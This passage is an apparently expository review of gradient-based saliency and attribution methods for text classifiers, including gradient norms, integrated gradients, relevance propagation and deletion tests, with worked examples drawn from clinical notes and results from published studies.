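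A nudge to $e_i$ changes $z$ in two ways. It changes $v_i$ directly, which contributes $\alpha_i w$ to the gradient. It also changes the attention score $q \cdot e_i$. When that score rises, $\alpha_i$ grows at the rate $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ and every other weight $\alpha_j$ shrinks at the rate $\alpha_i\alpha_j$, so $z$ moves at the rate $\alpha_i(v_i - z)$. Adding the two effects gives

$$g_i = \alpha_i\,[\,w + (v_i - z)\,q\,], \qquad \lVert g_i \rVert = \alpha_i\,\lVert w + (v_i - z)\,q \rVert$$

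The gradient norm is the attention weight times a second factor. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, prove the same result for a layer with several attention heads, where the gradient is the average of one such expression per head. They think this result partly explains why gradients and attention weights often correlate, but warn that the link may not hold in deeper networks.

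Deletion has an equally simple formula. When word $i$ disappears, the other attention weights all grow by the factor $1/(1-\alpha_i)$, and the word's influence is

$$z(x) - z(x') = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(v_i - z)$$

If $v_i = z$, deleting the word does not change the output, but its gradient norm is still $\alpha_i \lVert w \rVert$. A word can therefore receive high attention and have the largest gradient norm even when deleting it has no effect.

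A made-up three-word note comes close to this case. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0, 1)$, its logit is 0.212.

| Word | Embedding | Attention weight | Gradient norm | Absolute change on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metastatic | (2, 0) | 0.212 | 0.434 | 0.481 |
| patient | (0, 1) | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.288 |
| ambulating | (−1, 0) | 0.212 | 0.333 | 0.326 |

"Patient" ranks first by gradient norm but last by deletion. Its embedding attracts attention, but its $v_i$ of 0 is not far from the average of 0.212.

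Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) studied the same model in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* and found reasons to expect that training would not produce embeddings like these. They start from random embeddings and show that one training step moves each word's embedding along $w$, roughly in proportion to the word's *signed frequency*, which is its occurrences in positive texts minus those in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens. They then train $q$ on texts that each contain one decisive word among neutral ones. If $q$ settles into a direction, that direction gives the decisive words the highest attention. Words that get more attention then tend to contribute more, and a word like "patient" should not get most of the attention.

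Clinical data don't fit those assumptions well. If "patient" occurs once in each of 100 notes, and six of those notes precede a readmission (the proportion in the data used by Cao and colleagues), its signed count is 6 − 94 = −88, although the word doesn't help predict the outcome. A word found in five of the six positive notes and ten of the negative ones has a count of only −5. The first training step would therefore move "patient" much further. An intercept, which this model lacks, would probably reduce the effect as training went on.

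### Changing the scale of the embeddings

The length of a gradient also depends on how the model scales its embedding coordinates. Suppose two words in a note have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.8), so the first ranks higher. Halving the second coordinate of every stored embedding and doubling the weights that the next layer applies to that coordinate leaves the model's output unchanged for every text. But a change of a given size in the second coordinate now has twice the effect, so the gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 1.6), and the second word ranks higher.

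If the model stores half of an embedding coordinate and the next layer doubles it, the slope along that coordinate doubles, so gradient × input doesn't change. The same holds for any invertible matrix $A$. If the model stores $Ae_i$ in place of the embedding $e_i$ and the next layer undoes the change, the gradient $g_i$ becomes $(A^{-1})^{\top} g_i$, and its dot product with $Ae_i$ is still $g_i \cdot e_i$. The gradient norm, however, can change. Unless two gradients lie along the same line, some choice of $A$ reverses which one has the larger norm.

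Potts's *Analysis methods in NLP* lists *implementation invariance* among the properties wanted in an attribution method, which requires that two models with identical input-output behaviour get identical attributions. Gradient norms have this property if the inputs are vectors, but the example above shows that they lack it if the inputs are texts, as they are for anyone reading a clinical note. More generally, people can build models whose gradients mislead while their outputs stay the same.

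One remedy that keeps the score non-negative is to measure nudges to an embedding against the spread of the vocabulary. The score becomes $\sqrt{g_i^{\top} \Sigma\, g_i}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word embeddings, and it stays the same under any such change of units. It estimates how much the logit would typically vary if the nudges had the same covariance as the word embeddings.

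### The missing sign

Because a norm has no sign, ranking words by gradient norm would list "metastatic", which raises the logit in the three-word note, alongside "ambulating", which lowers it. Pooling can't recover the direction of each word's effect.

Lopardo and colleagues show the same thing in a trained sentiment model. Every method they compared gave a high score to the word "questionable", but only gradient × input and LIME marked it as negative. LIME replaces random subsets of the words with a placeholder, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a linear model to the outputs. For the one-layer model and long texts, Lopardo and colleagues prove that a word's LIME score is approximately

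$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,(\alpha_i v_i - \alpha_h v_h)$$

where $h$ stands for the placeholder in the same position. This score has a sign, and it is near zero when the model treats the word much like the placeholder.

The sign of gradient × input depends on another arbitrary convention, the location of the zero vector. A word with gradient (1, 0) and embedding (0.5, 0) has a score of +0.5. If we subtract (1, 0) from every embedding and the next layer adds it back, the logits and gradients stay the same, but the word's embedding becomes (−0.5, 0) and its score becomes −0.5. The gradient norm does not change under this shift. It does change if the embeddings are rescaled and the next layer compensates, which leaves gradient × input the same.

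### Small nudges and whole words

A gradient describes nudges too small to turn one word into another. In the three-word note, consider replacing "metastatic" with a second "patient". The gradient at "metastatic" is (0.212, 0.379), and the embedding moves by (−2, 1). Assuming a constant slope, the logit should change by

$$0.212 \times (-2) + 0.379 \times 1 = -0.045$$

The actual change is −0.367, about eight times the estimate. The new word draws attention away from "ambulating" and, unlike "metastatic", adds nothing to the logit. The slope at the starting point does not capture how these two effects combine. Replacing "metastatic" with "ambulating" does not change the attention weights, and in that case the estimate is exact. The error therefore depends on the replacement word, which the gradient norm does not take into account.

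The gradient norm is the slope in the steepest direction, which may be very different from the direction from one word to another. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. If the directions between words were random relative to the gradient, the slope towards a typical replacement would be under 4% of the norm.

Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, explain why the gradient's direction may have little to do with language. In their analysis, the training data occupy only some of the input dimensions. Training hardly changes a network's weights in the unused dimensions, so the gradient there mostly reflects the random initial weights. That part of the gradient is also large. According to earlier theory for a two-layer network, its norm exceeds a fixed constant, whereas the average slope between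 two real inputs should be on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions. They represented film reviews with 32,000 numbers each, for which $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.006, and found that 6,000 dimensions captured practically all the variation.

They propose training several additional copies of the network from different random starts. Gradients should be similar across the copies where the data determined them and differ where chance did. Their method discards every word whose gradient norm exceeds a threshold, which removes the words that a norm ranking puts first, then ranks the rest by how closely their gradients align across the copies. In one negative film review, the ten words with the largest norms were neutral, while the method chose words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". One review is weak evidence, and the theory may not apply to a pretrained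 transformer. Copies of BioClinicalBERT fine-tuned from the same starting weights would also share any random effects of pretraining, so similar gradients would be weaker evidence that the data determined them.

A cruder response is to take a bigger step. Gholizadeh and Zhou point out that a slope estimated from a finite step can change a lot with step size, and that larger steps tend to give more stable results. The limiting case is to replace the word in the note and run the model again, which needs no gradient.

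### Saturation and integrated gradients

Some evidence stops mattering once there is enough of it. Potts uses the function

$$M(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and all of it is due to $x$, since $M(0) = 0$. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient norm is zero and gradient × input is zero as well.

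Clinicians copy the same finding forward from day to day, so clinical notes give a model many opportunities to saturate. Suppose a model outputs $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the first paragraph of the note mentions septic shock and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is the same for the second paragraph. When both paragraphs mention it, the gradient with respect to each input is zero. Deleting either mention leaves the output at 1, and deleting both lowers it to 0. Saturation can therefore hide a dependence from tests that remove one word at a time, as well as from gradients.

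*Integrated gradients* addresses this problem by averaging slopes along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. For text, it sums the results over each token's 768 coordinates. In Potts's example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the septic shock example, each mention gets 0.5. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*.

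The scores explain a prediction relative to the baseline, so the choice of baseline has a large effect. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the whole path in Potts's example lies on the flat part of the function, and the score drops from 1 to 0. Text has no obvious neutral input to use as a baseline. Potts's BERT example keeps the markers at the start and end of the text and replaces everything else with padding tokens. Other options are zero vectors and mask tokens, and a clinical researcher might prefer an unremarkable note.

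Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left integrated gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, partly because, they argue, a user cannot tune the baseline without a known right answer. The path from the baseline to the input also passes through vectors that correspond to no word, so the method averages many gradients that are doubtful for the same reason as the single gradient. Integrated gradients does account for saturation, but its scores also depend on how the model behaves on meaningless inputs.

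### Attention layers, normalisation layers and relevance propagation

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of a transformer that distort gradient × input. They found that two kinds of layer violate their criterion, *conservation*. It requires the scores of a layer's inputs to add up to the scores of its outputs, so that every word ends up with a share of the logit.

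One is attention. For the one-layer model, the gradient formula gives

$$\sum_i g_i \cdot e_i = z + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(v_i - z)\,(q \cdot e_i)$$

The last term is the attention-weighted covariance between what the words contribute and how strongly they attract attention. It is zero only if the two are uncorrelated, which is unlikely when both depend on the same embedding. In the three-word note it is −0.122, so the scores add up to 0.090, while the logit is 0.212.

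The other is *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \text{Var}(x)}}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Gradient × input measures the slope in the direction of $x$, which is practically zero because doubling $x$ leaves $y$ practically unchanged. Ali and colleagues prove that the scores before the layer add up to only $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{Var}(x))$ of the total after it, which they call a relevance collapse.

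BioClinicalBERT, like BERT, applies layer normalisation immediately after adding the token, segment and position vectors to form $e_i$. Gradient × input computed from that sum is therefore close to zero for every word in every note, however much the prediction depends on the word. A researcher can multiply by the token vector $t_i$ alone, or start from the normalised vector, but these are different scores and can give different rankings. Sushil and colleagues found an advantage for gradient × input in recurrent networks, where this problem need not arise.

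Normalisation distorts the gradient norm, though it doesn't make it collapse. The layer divides each vector by its standard deviation, which also divides the gradient by that amount. If two words have embeddings that differ only in scale, the model treats them identically after normalisation, but the word whose embedding has half the standard deviation gets twice the gradient norm.

Ali and colleagues' repair is to treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants while differentiating, then compute gradient × input as usual. This takes a few lines of code. It turns out to be a form of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with the logit and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed. In the formula below, $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $W_{ij}$ is the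 weight from input $i$ to unit $j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Gholizadeh and Zhou explain, using a picture of a car, that sensitivity analysis identifies what would make the image more or less like a car, while relevance propagation identifies what makes it a car.

The next table gives the signed scores for the three-word note. The baseline for integrated gradients is zero vectors, and the totals were calculated before rounding.

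| Score | metastatic | patient | ambulating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.424 | −0.122 | −0.212 | 0.090 |
| Gradient × input, attention held constant | 0.424 | 0 | −0.212 | 0.212 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.547 | −0.062 | −0.274 | 0.212 |
| Influence (deletion) | 0.481 | −0.288 | −0.326 | −0.133 |

Ranked by absolute size, all three gradient-based scores put the words in the same order as deletion does, unlike the gradient norm. The scores from both conserving methods add up to the logit. However, holding attention constant gives "patient" a score of exactly zero, because a word that affects the prediction only by drawing attention away from other words scores zero under this method. Deleting "patient" changes the logit by 0.288.

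A variant, AttnLRP, tries to correct this by assigning half of the relevance to each factor where the network multiplies an attention weight by a vector. Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP also amounts to gradient × input on a slightly modified network. For the three-word note, it halves every score in the first row, so the order stays the same. In a deep network, the halving affects some paths more than others, so the order can change. On a grammar test, plain gradient norms did about as well as AttnLRP with BERT but barely beat random scores with Llama 3, so the best method seems to depend on the model.

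Splitting relevance in half has its own flaw. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$. For the values 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. A program that computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ gives 12 to $x_3$ and splits the other 12 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, for scores of 6, 6 and 12. A program that computes $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ gives scores of 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, with the same gradients, but the top-ranked input depends on where the brackets are. Deletion gives all three inputs the same score, because setting any one of them to zero changes the output by 24.

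Ali and colleagues' version avoids the split by ignoring one side of the product, and in You and colleagues' tests with BERT it agreed with deletion at least as well as AttnLRP did. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules of relevance propagation to the graph of operations that differentiation software records as the model runs, so researchers shouldn't need to write special code for each architecture. But the graph also records the order of multiplication, so the bracket problem presumably remains wherever the rules split a product.

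### The impossibility theorems

Adding up to the output sounds like a mark of quality, and many users prefer integrated gradients to plain gradients on that account. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this preference can be a mistake. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear:

- A method is *complete* if its scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline.
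- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, meet both conditions. The theorem concerns a user who sees only a method's scores and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near $x$, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". It states that no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing over all the models in a reasonably rich class:

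$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first description across all models that fit it. Sensitivity is the same measure for the second description. Choosing between the two descriptions by coin toss gives 0.5 for both measures.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare these two functions:

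$$f_1(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 1 \\ 3 - x & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at $x = 2$ the first function is rising and the second is falling, so the plain gradients, 0.5 and −1, distinguish them. The general proof similarly relies on the fact that a flexible model can vary between the input and the baseline in a way that gives the score any chosen value, without changing how the model behaves near the input.

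The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of moderate size are. Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous inputs and expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few values. The result is worst-case, so it doesn't imply that integrated gradients fails on any particular trained model. But failures also occur outside contrived cases. For the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the true slope at $x = 1$ between a quarter and a half of the time.

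The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients. Gradient norms don't add up to anything meaningful, and gradient × input is not complete in general, as the total of 0.090 showed. LIME isn't covered either. Nor is relevance propagation, because its results depend on how the network is programmed, while the theorem covers only methods that depend on just the function, the baseline and the input. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that gradient saliency is no better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds at detecting whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. In their experiments on tabular data and images, gradients sometimes did much better than SHAP and integrated gradients, and sometimes did no better than guessing.

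That guarantee doesn't help much with words, because it requires a neighbourhood small enough for the slope to stay nearly constant, and the move from "metastatic" to "patient" was already too far in a model with two dimensions. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula implies that five random trials detect a change of at least 0.01 within a range of 0.05 about 92% of the time when a single number varies. When ten numbers vary, they estimate that roughly 20,000 trials are needed. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so searching all the vectors around a 768-number embedding is infeasible. But a word can only be replaced by another word, and BERT's vocabulary has roughly 30,000 entries, so a computer can try every single-token replacement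 at one position in a note.

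## Tests that plant or remove words

The three-word note is a made-up example, with vectors chosen to make the gradient norm fail. Finding out how often the norm fails in trained models requires experiments. Some researchers plant words whose importance they know in advance, while others remove words and measure how the output changes.

### Planting words that decide the label

Normally nobody can mark a saliency ranking right or wrong, because nobody knows which words the network used. Bastings and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by adding a rule of their own to the training data. They copied some of the texts in a dataset, inserted invented words that occurred nowhere else, and let those words set the label regardless of what the text said. The copies made the training data 20% larger. The datasets were single sentences from film reviews (SST-2,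 about 20 tokens each), full reviews (IMDB, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. They tried three rules on each:

- *Single word*: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- *Word in context*: "#0" or "#1" sets the label only if another special word is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both words are present, and the one that comes first sets the label.

For the two-word rules, they also inserted single special words into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so a model could not succeed by reacting to one special word alone.

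Models trained on the altered data got at least 99.7% of new rule-governed texts right. Models trained on the original data got 50% of them right, which is chance, so only the planted words could have predicted the labels. A faithful ranking should put those words first. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top one or two words (depending on the rule) that were planted. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets.

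| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
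| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm scored almost perfectly and did clearly better than more elaborate methods. Its one weaker score, 0.87, was on the long reviews. Using the L1 norm, or gradients of the probability instead of the logit, worked equally well.

On the LSTM, the norm typically found one of the two planted words and missed the other. In the long reviews with an ordered pair, a reader would have had to go down to rank 50, on average, to find both. Sushil and colleagues also found that gradient × input beat the norm on LSTMs, using artificial sepsis documents. On BERT, the norm does better than gradient × input. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

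Two popular methods failed on BERT. Gradient × input may have failed because of the collapse that Ali and colleagues found at normalisation layers. Averaging a gradient's 768 signed entries reached a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46, which layer normalisation can also explain. BERT subtracts the mean from each embedding immediately after forming it, so raising all 768 numbers equally changes nothing, and the gradient's signed entries must add up to exactly zero. Any ranking based on their average would then consist of rounding errors. These tend to be larger where the gradient is larger, but their sign is arbitrary, so a planted word would land near the top of some lists and near the bottom of others. The results fit this pattern. For single words in long reviews, precision was 0.41, yet the planted word's average rank was 132, compared with 120 for random scores on the LSTM.

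The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. The method found 71% of the ordered pairs in the short sentences with mask tokens as the baseline, but only 14% with padding tokens.

### Why a planted word is an easy case

A planted word carries all the evidence for the label. In a real discharge summary, the evidence for readmission may be spread over drug names, laboratory values and earlier admissions, each of which moves the logit a little, and there may be no correct answer about which matters most. These experiments also did not test for saturation, because the planted rules did not repeat evidence the way copied notes do.

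The planted words were also new to the model's vocabulary, so their embeddings had no other meaning. The precision figures cover only texts in which a rule was active. They don't show whether a lone "#0", which activates no rule, would also have had the largest norm in its text. This matters for a clinical vocabulary, where the main worry is words that have large norms but do not affect the prediction. All the figures come from one training run per model.

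Ebert and colleagues used the same kind of norm on planted and real patterns. They planted a two-word rule in SST-2 and clustered the texts by their most salient words. One cluster contained all 227 texts that the rule applied to and no others. When they clustered real film reviews, only about half of those with a numerical rating ended up together. Most of the missing reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring words. Without a planted rule, the ranking alone is not enough to tell whether the model relied on other words in those reviews or the norm missed the rating.

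The same uncertainty affects the most striking result against the norm. In the film review, Melamed and Caruana found that the ten words with the largest norms were all neutral. They reported something similar for a classifier that detects malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language that network administrators use. One script downloaded a file, decoded it and ran the result. The largest norms fell on routine network settings at the start of the script. Melamed and Caruana's own method picked out the download address and the commands for decoding and execution.

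Both cases test plausibility. Malicious scripts may often open with the same settings, so the detector could have learned to use them. Melamed and Caruana did not report removing the neutral words to see whether the prediction changed. The two examples also come from classifiers with much smaller embeddings than BERT's, so they don't contradict the planted-word results, but they do show that the largest norms don't always fall on sensible words.

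### How deletion tests work

A deletion test removes words in the order of their scores and records the model's output after each step. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define the usual measure, the area over the perturbation curve, as

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-r_1,\dots,-r_i})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the order of removal, $N$ is the number of words, and $f$ is the model's output, usually the probability of the class it originally predicted. Removing the highest-scoring words first gives *comprehensiveness*, which should be large. Removing the lowest-scoring words first gives *sufficiency*, which should be small because low-scoring words should have little effect on the output.

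These measures depend on the model as well as on the ranking. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models that each have four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing its inputs in the correct order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, and the average of these drops is a comprehensiveness of 0.75. The second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its comprehensiveness is 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, and the second model scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs. A readmission model that combines fifty weak signs would get a poor score however good the explanation was.

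Trained models differ even more. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible value averaged around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a value of 0.25 would be nearly ideal for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared such values across models. Their correction rescales each value between the lowest and highest that any order of removal could reach:

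$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders, so longer texts need an approximate search. This took about ten minutes on a data-centre processor for a 512-token text and a model of BERT's size. The correction often changed which model's explanations scored as more faithful, but it rarely changed how the methods ranked within one model. The tests covered gradient × input and integrated gradients, not the gradient norm. A researcher can probably skip the correction when comparing gradient norms with another method on one clinical model, but needs it when comparing two clinical models.

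A discharge summary with most of its words removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is unnatural, regardless of which words were removed. This flaw is more basic, and normalising does not fix it. Edin and colleagues replaced words with mask tokens instead of deleting them, which keeps the length but still produces unnatural text. Removing the same number of words at random is a useful control, since the effect of unnatural text should be roughly similar.

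### Comparing gradients with random words

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) included both the gradient norm (L1) and a random order in the deletion tests in *NormXLogit*. They fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa (a later model of the same type) and the generative model LLaMA 2, then masked or deleted increasing shares of the top-ranked words. The datasets are SST-2 (film review sentences), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). The figures are average falls in the probability of the predicted class, so higher is better.

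| Task | BERT, random | BERT, norm | DeBERTa, random | DeBERTa, norm | LLaMA 2, random | LLaMA 2, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.245 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.216 |
| MNLI | 0.361 | 0.460 | 0.445 | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| QNLI | 0.273 | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 0.334 |

On BERT, the norm beat random deletion in every task, but DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through all of BERT's layers, did much better, scoring 0.574, 0.585 and 0.460. The norm's advantage over random deletion was between a quarter and a half of DecompX's. Finding one decisive word, as in the planted-word tests, is evidently easier than correctly ranking all the words of an ordinary text.

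On LLaMA 2, the norm did worse than random for film reviews, about the same as random for MNLI, and better for QNLI. For the reviews, even ordering the words by the length of their embeddings worked better than the norm, at 0.299. That length doesn't depend on the other words in the text and can be computed without a gradient.

Newer tests of generative models give similarly mixed results. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

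Of 56 combinations of model, task and method, 18 had win rates below 50%. Four of those used attention weights and 14 used gradients, so gradients fell below chance in half of their 28 combinations, though in some cases only just. When win rates were below chance, the highest scores went to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", instead of adjectives like "gorgeous". But gradients reached 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Basu and Chakraborty call the method "gradient", which can refer to either norms or signed sums, so their results may not all apply to norms.

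Rewording the prompt could reverse the result. For GPT-2 on the same task, gradients had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% under three different prompts. The model's accuracy was only 31% to 34% with three possible answers, which is about chance. Even so, anyone who asks a generative model about a patient's risk should check more than one wording.

To see whether strange text affected the results, Basu and Chakraborty also replaced the unwanted tokens with tokens from other examples instead of deleting them. In their illustration, keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a film review beats 92% of random sets when the other words are deleted, but 68% when they are replaced. In one real case, replacement lowered the win rate for attention from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's stayed at about 83%. For full-length film reviews, most models had higher win rates under replacement. Clinical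 notes are longer still, which is a reason to distrust a result based on deletion alone.

On BERT, gradients did significantly better than random sets in 57.4% of the long film reviews but in none of the short sentences. The test would miss a modest advantage in the short sentences, because with 100 random sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing 500 texts at once, no text can count as significant unless about 50 reach that minimum.

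Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a gentler test that sets each token's embedding to zero at random, with a probability that depends on the token's score. They found that this test favours methods whose scores are high on average, because those methods keep more of the text. With Llama 3.1 on film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and plain gradients about 21. Random scores did better on sufficiency, though slightly worse on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

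After this correction, plain gradients beat random scores on sufficiency for both models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. On comprehensiveness, gradients clearly beat random scores for one model and narrowly lost to them for the other, 0.490 to 0.499. Nearly all the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had misranked the top words, so a list of the ten most important words in a note may be unreliable.

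### Removing the least important words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used *input reduction*, which deletes the lowest-scoring word, recomputes the scores and repeats, stopping before the prediction changes. If low-scoring words are unimportant, the remaining words should be the evidence for the prediction.

Input reduction usually left nonsense. One model read a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction shortened the question to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, input reduction cut questions and sentences to an average of about two words. People's scores on the reading task fell from 81 to 32 when they saw the shortened questions. When people were asked to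 choose between these and randomly shortened ones, they split almost evenly.

Feng and colleagues blame the models more than the scores. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos". The model's answer and confidence hardly changed, so the word's low score was correct, but the model should have needed the word to answer. These models had not been trained to give uncertain predictions on meaningless text. When Feng and colleagues trained them to do so on the text left after words were removed, the shortest questions for the reading task grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy did not fall.

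Feng and colleagues scored words by gradient × input in models that predate BERT. They report that selecting words for removal by these scores gave the same words as actually deleting each word in turn. This supports gradient × input as a shortcut for testing single-word deletions in those models, but it isn't evidence about gradient norms.

The larger problem for anyone reading a ranked list is that removing a single word can change the ranking. In one question about a company that "won free advertisement", the word "advertisement" went from most to least important after one other word was removed, according to scores based on deleting each word in turn. The top five words of a note may therefore not be enough to produce the prediction, and the words at the bottom may still matter as a group.

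### Comparing a trained model with an untrained one

A *randomisation test* computes the same scores for a model that has not learned the task. If the ranking stays the same, it cannot reflect what the trained model learned. The averaging model described earlier fails this test because its pooled norms depend only on the lengths of the notes, so any random vector $w$ gives the same ranking as a trained one.

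In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models to recognise serious cases among Swedish reports of suspected side effects. They ranked about 17,600 words by integrated gradients pooled over 2,997 reports, both for the fine-tuned models and for a version of each model before fine-tuning. Over the whole shared vocabulary, the rankings before and after were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.10 and 0.04. For a smaller set of words that the agency's assessors use to find serious cases, the correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.18.

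This result is encouraging, but signed scores pass the test more easily than gradient norms do. The untrained versions had already learned Swedish and lacked only a trained output layer. A random output layer makes the sign of every score arbitrary, which could bring the correlation close to zero even if the same words had the largest absolute scores. Gradient norms have no sign, so an untrained model might well produce a similar norm ranking. Anyone with a fine-tuned clinical model can check this by replacing the output layer's weights with random numbers and ranking the vocabulary again.

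The four fine-tuned models also ranked words differently from one another. The correlations between their rankings were only 0.22 to 0.34, although their accuracies were all between 81% and 83%. With *expected gradients*, which uses many real reports as baselines instead of one artificial text, the correlations fell to between 0.07 and 0.10. Some of the disagreement comes from the thousands of words with scores near zero, whose order means little. Even so, one model's ranking is weak evidence about which words other models use for the same task.

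### Deletion and incoherent text in discharge summaries

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on hospital notes, using LIME rather than gradient saliency. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model, on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median.

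In 20 of the summaries, they removed the ten words with the highest LIME scores one at a time. The model's confidence typically fell sharply after the first one or two and levelled off after three or four. Removing random words had a weaker, more gradual effect. Only a few of the top ten words therefore made much difference. If gradient rankings behave the same way, counting how often a word reaches the top ten would mix a few influential words with many that hardly matter. Deletion curves for the gradient norm would show whether gradient rankings follow this pattern.

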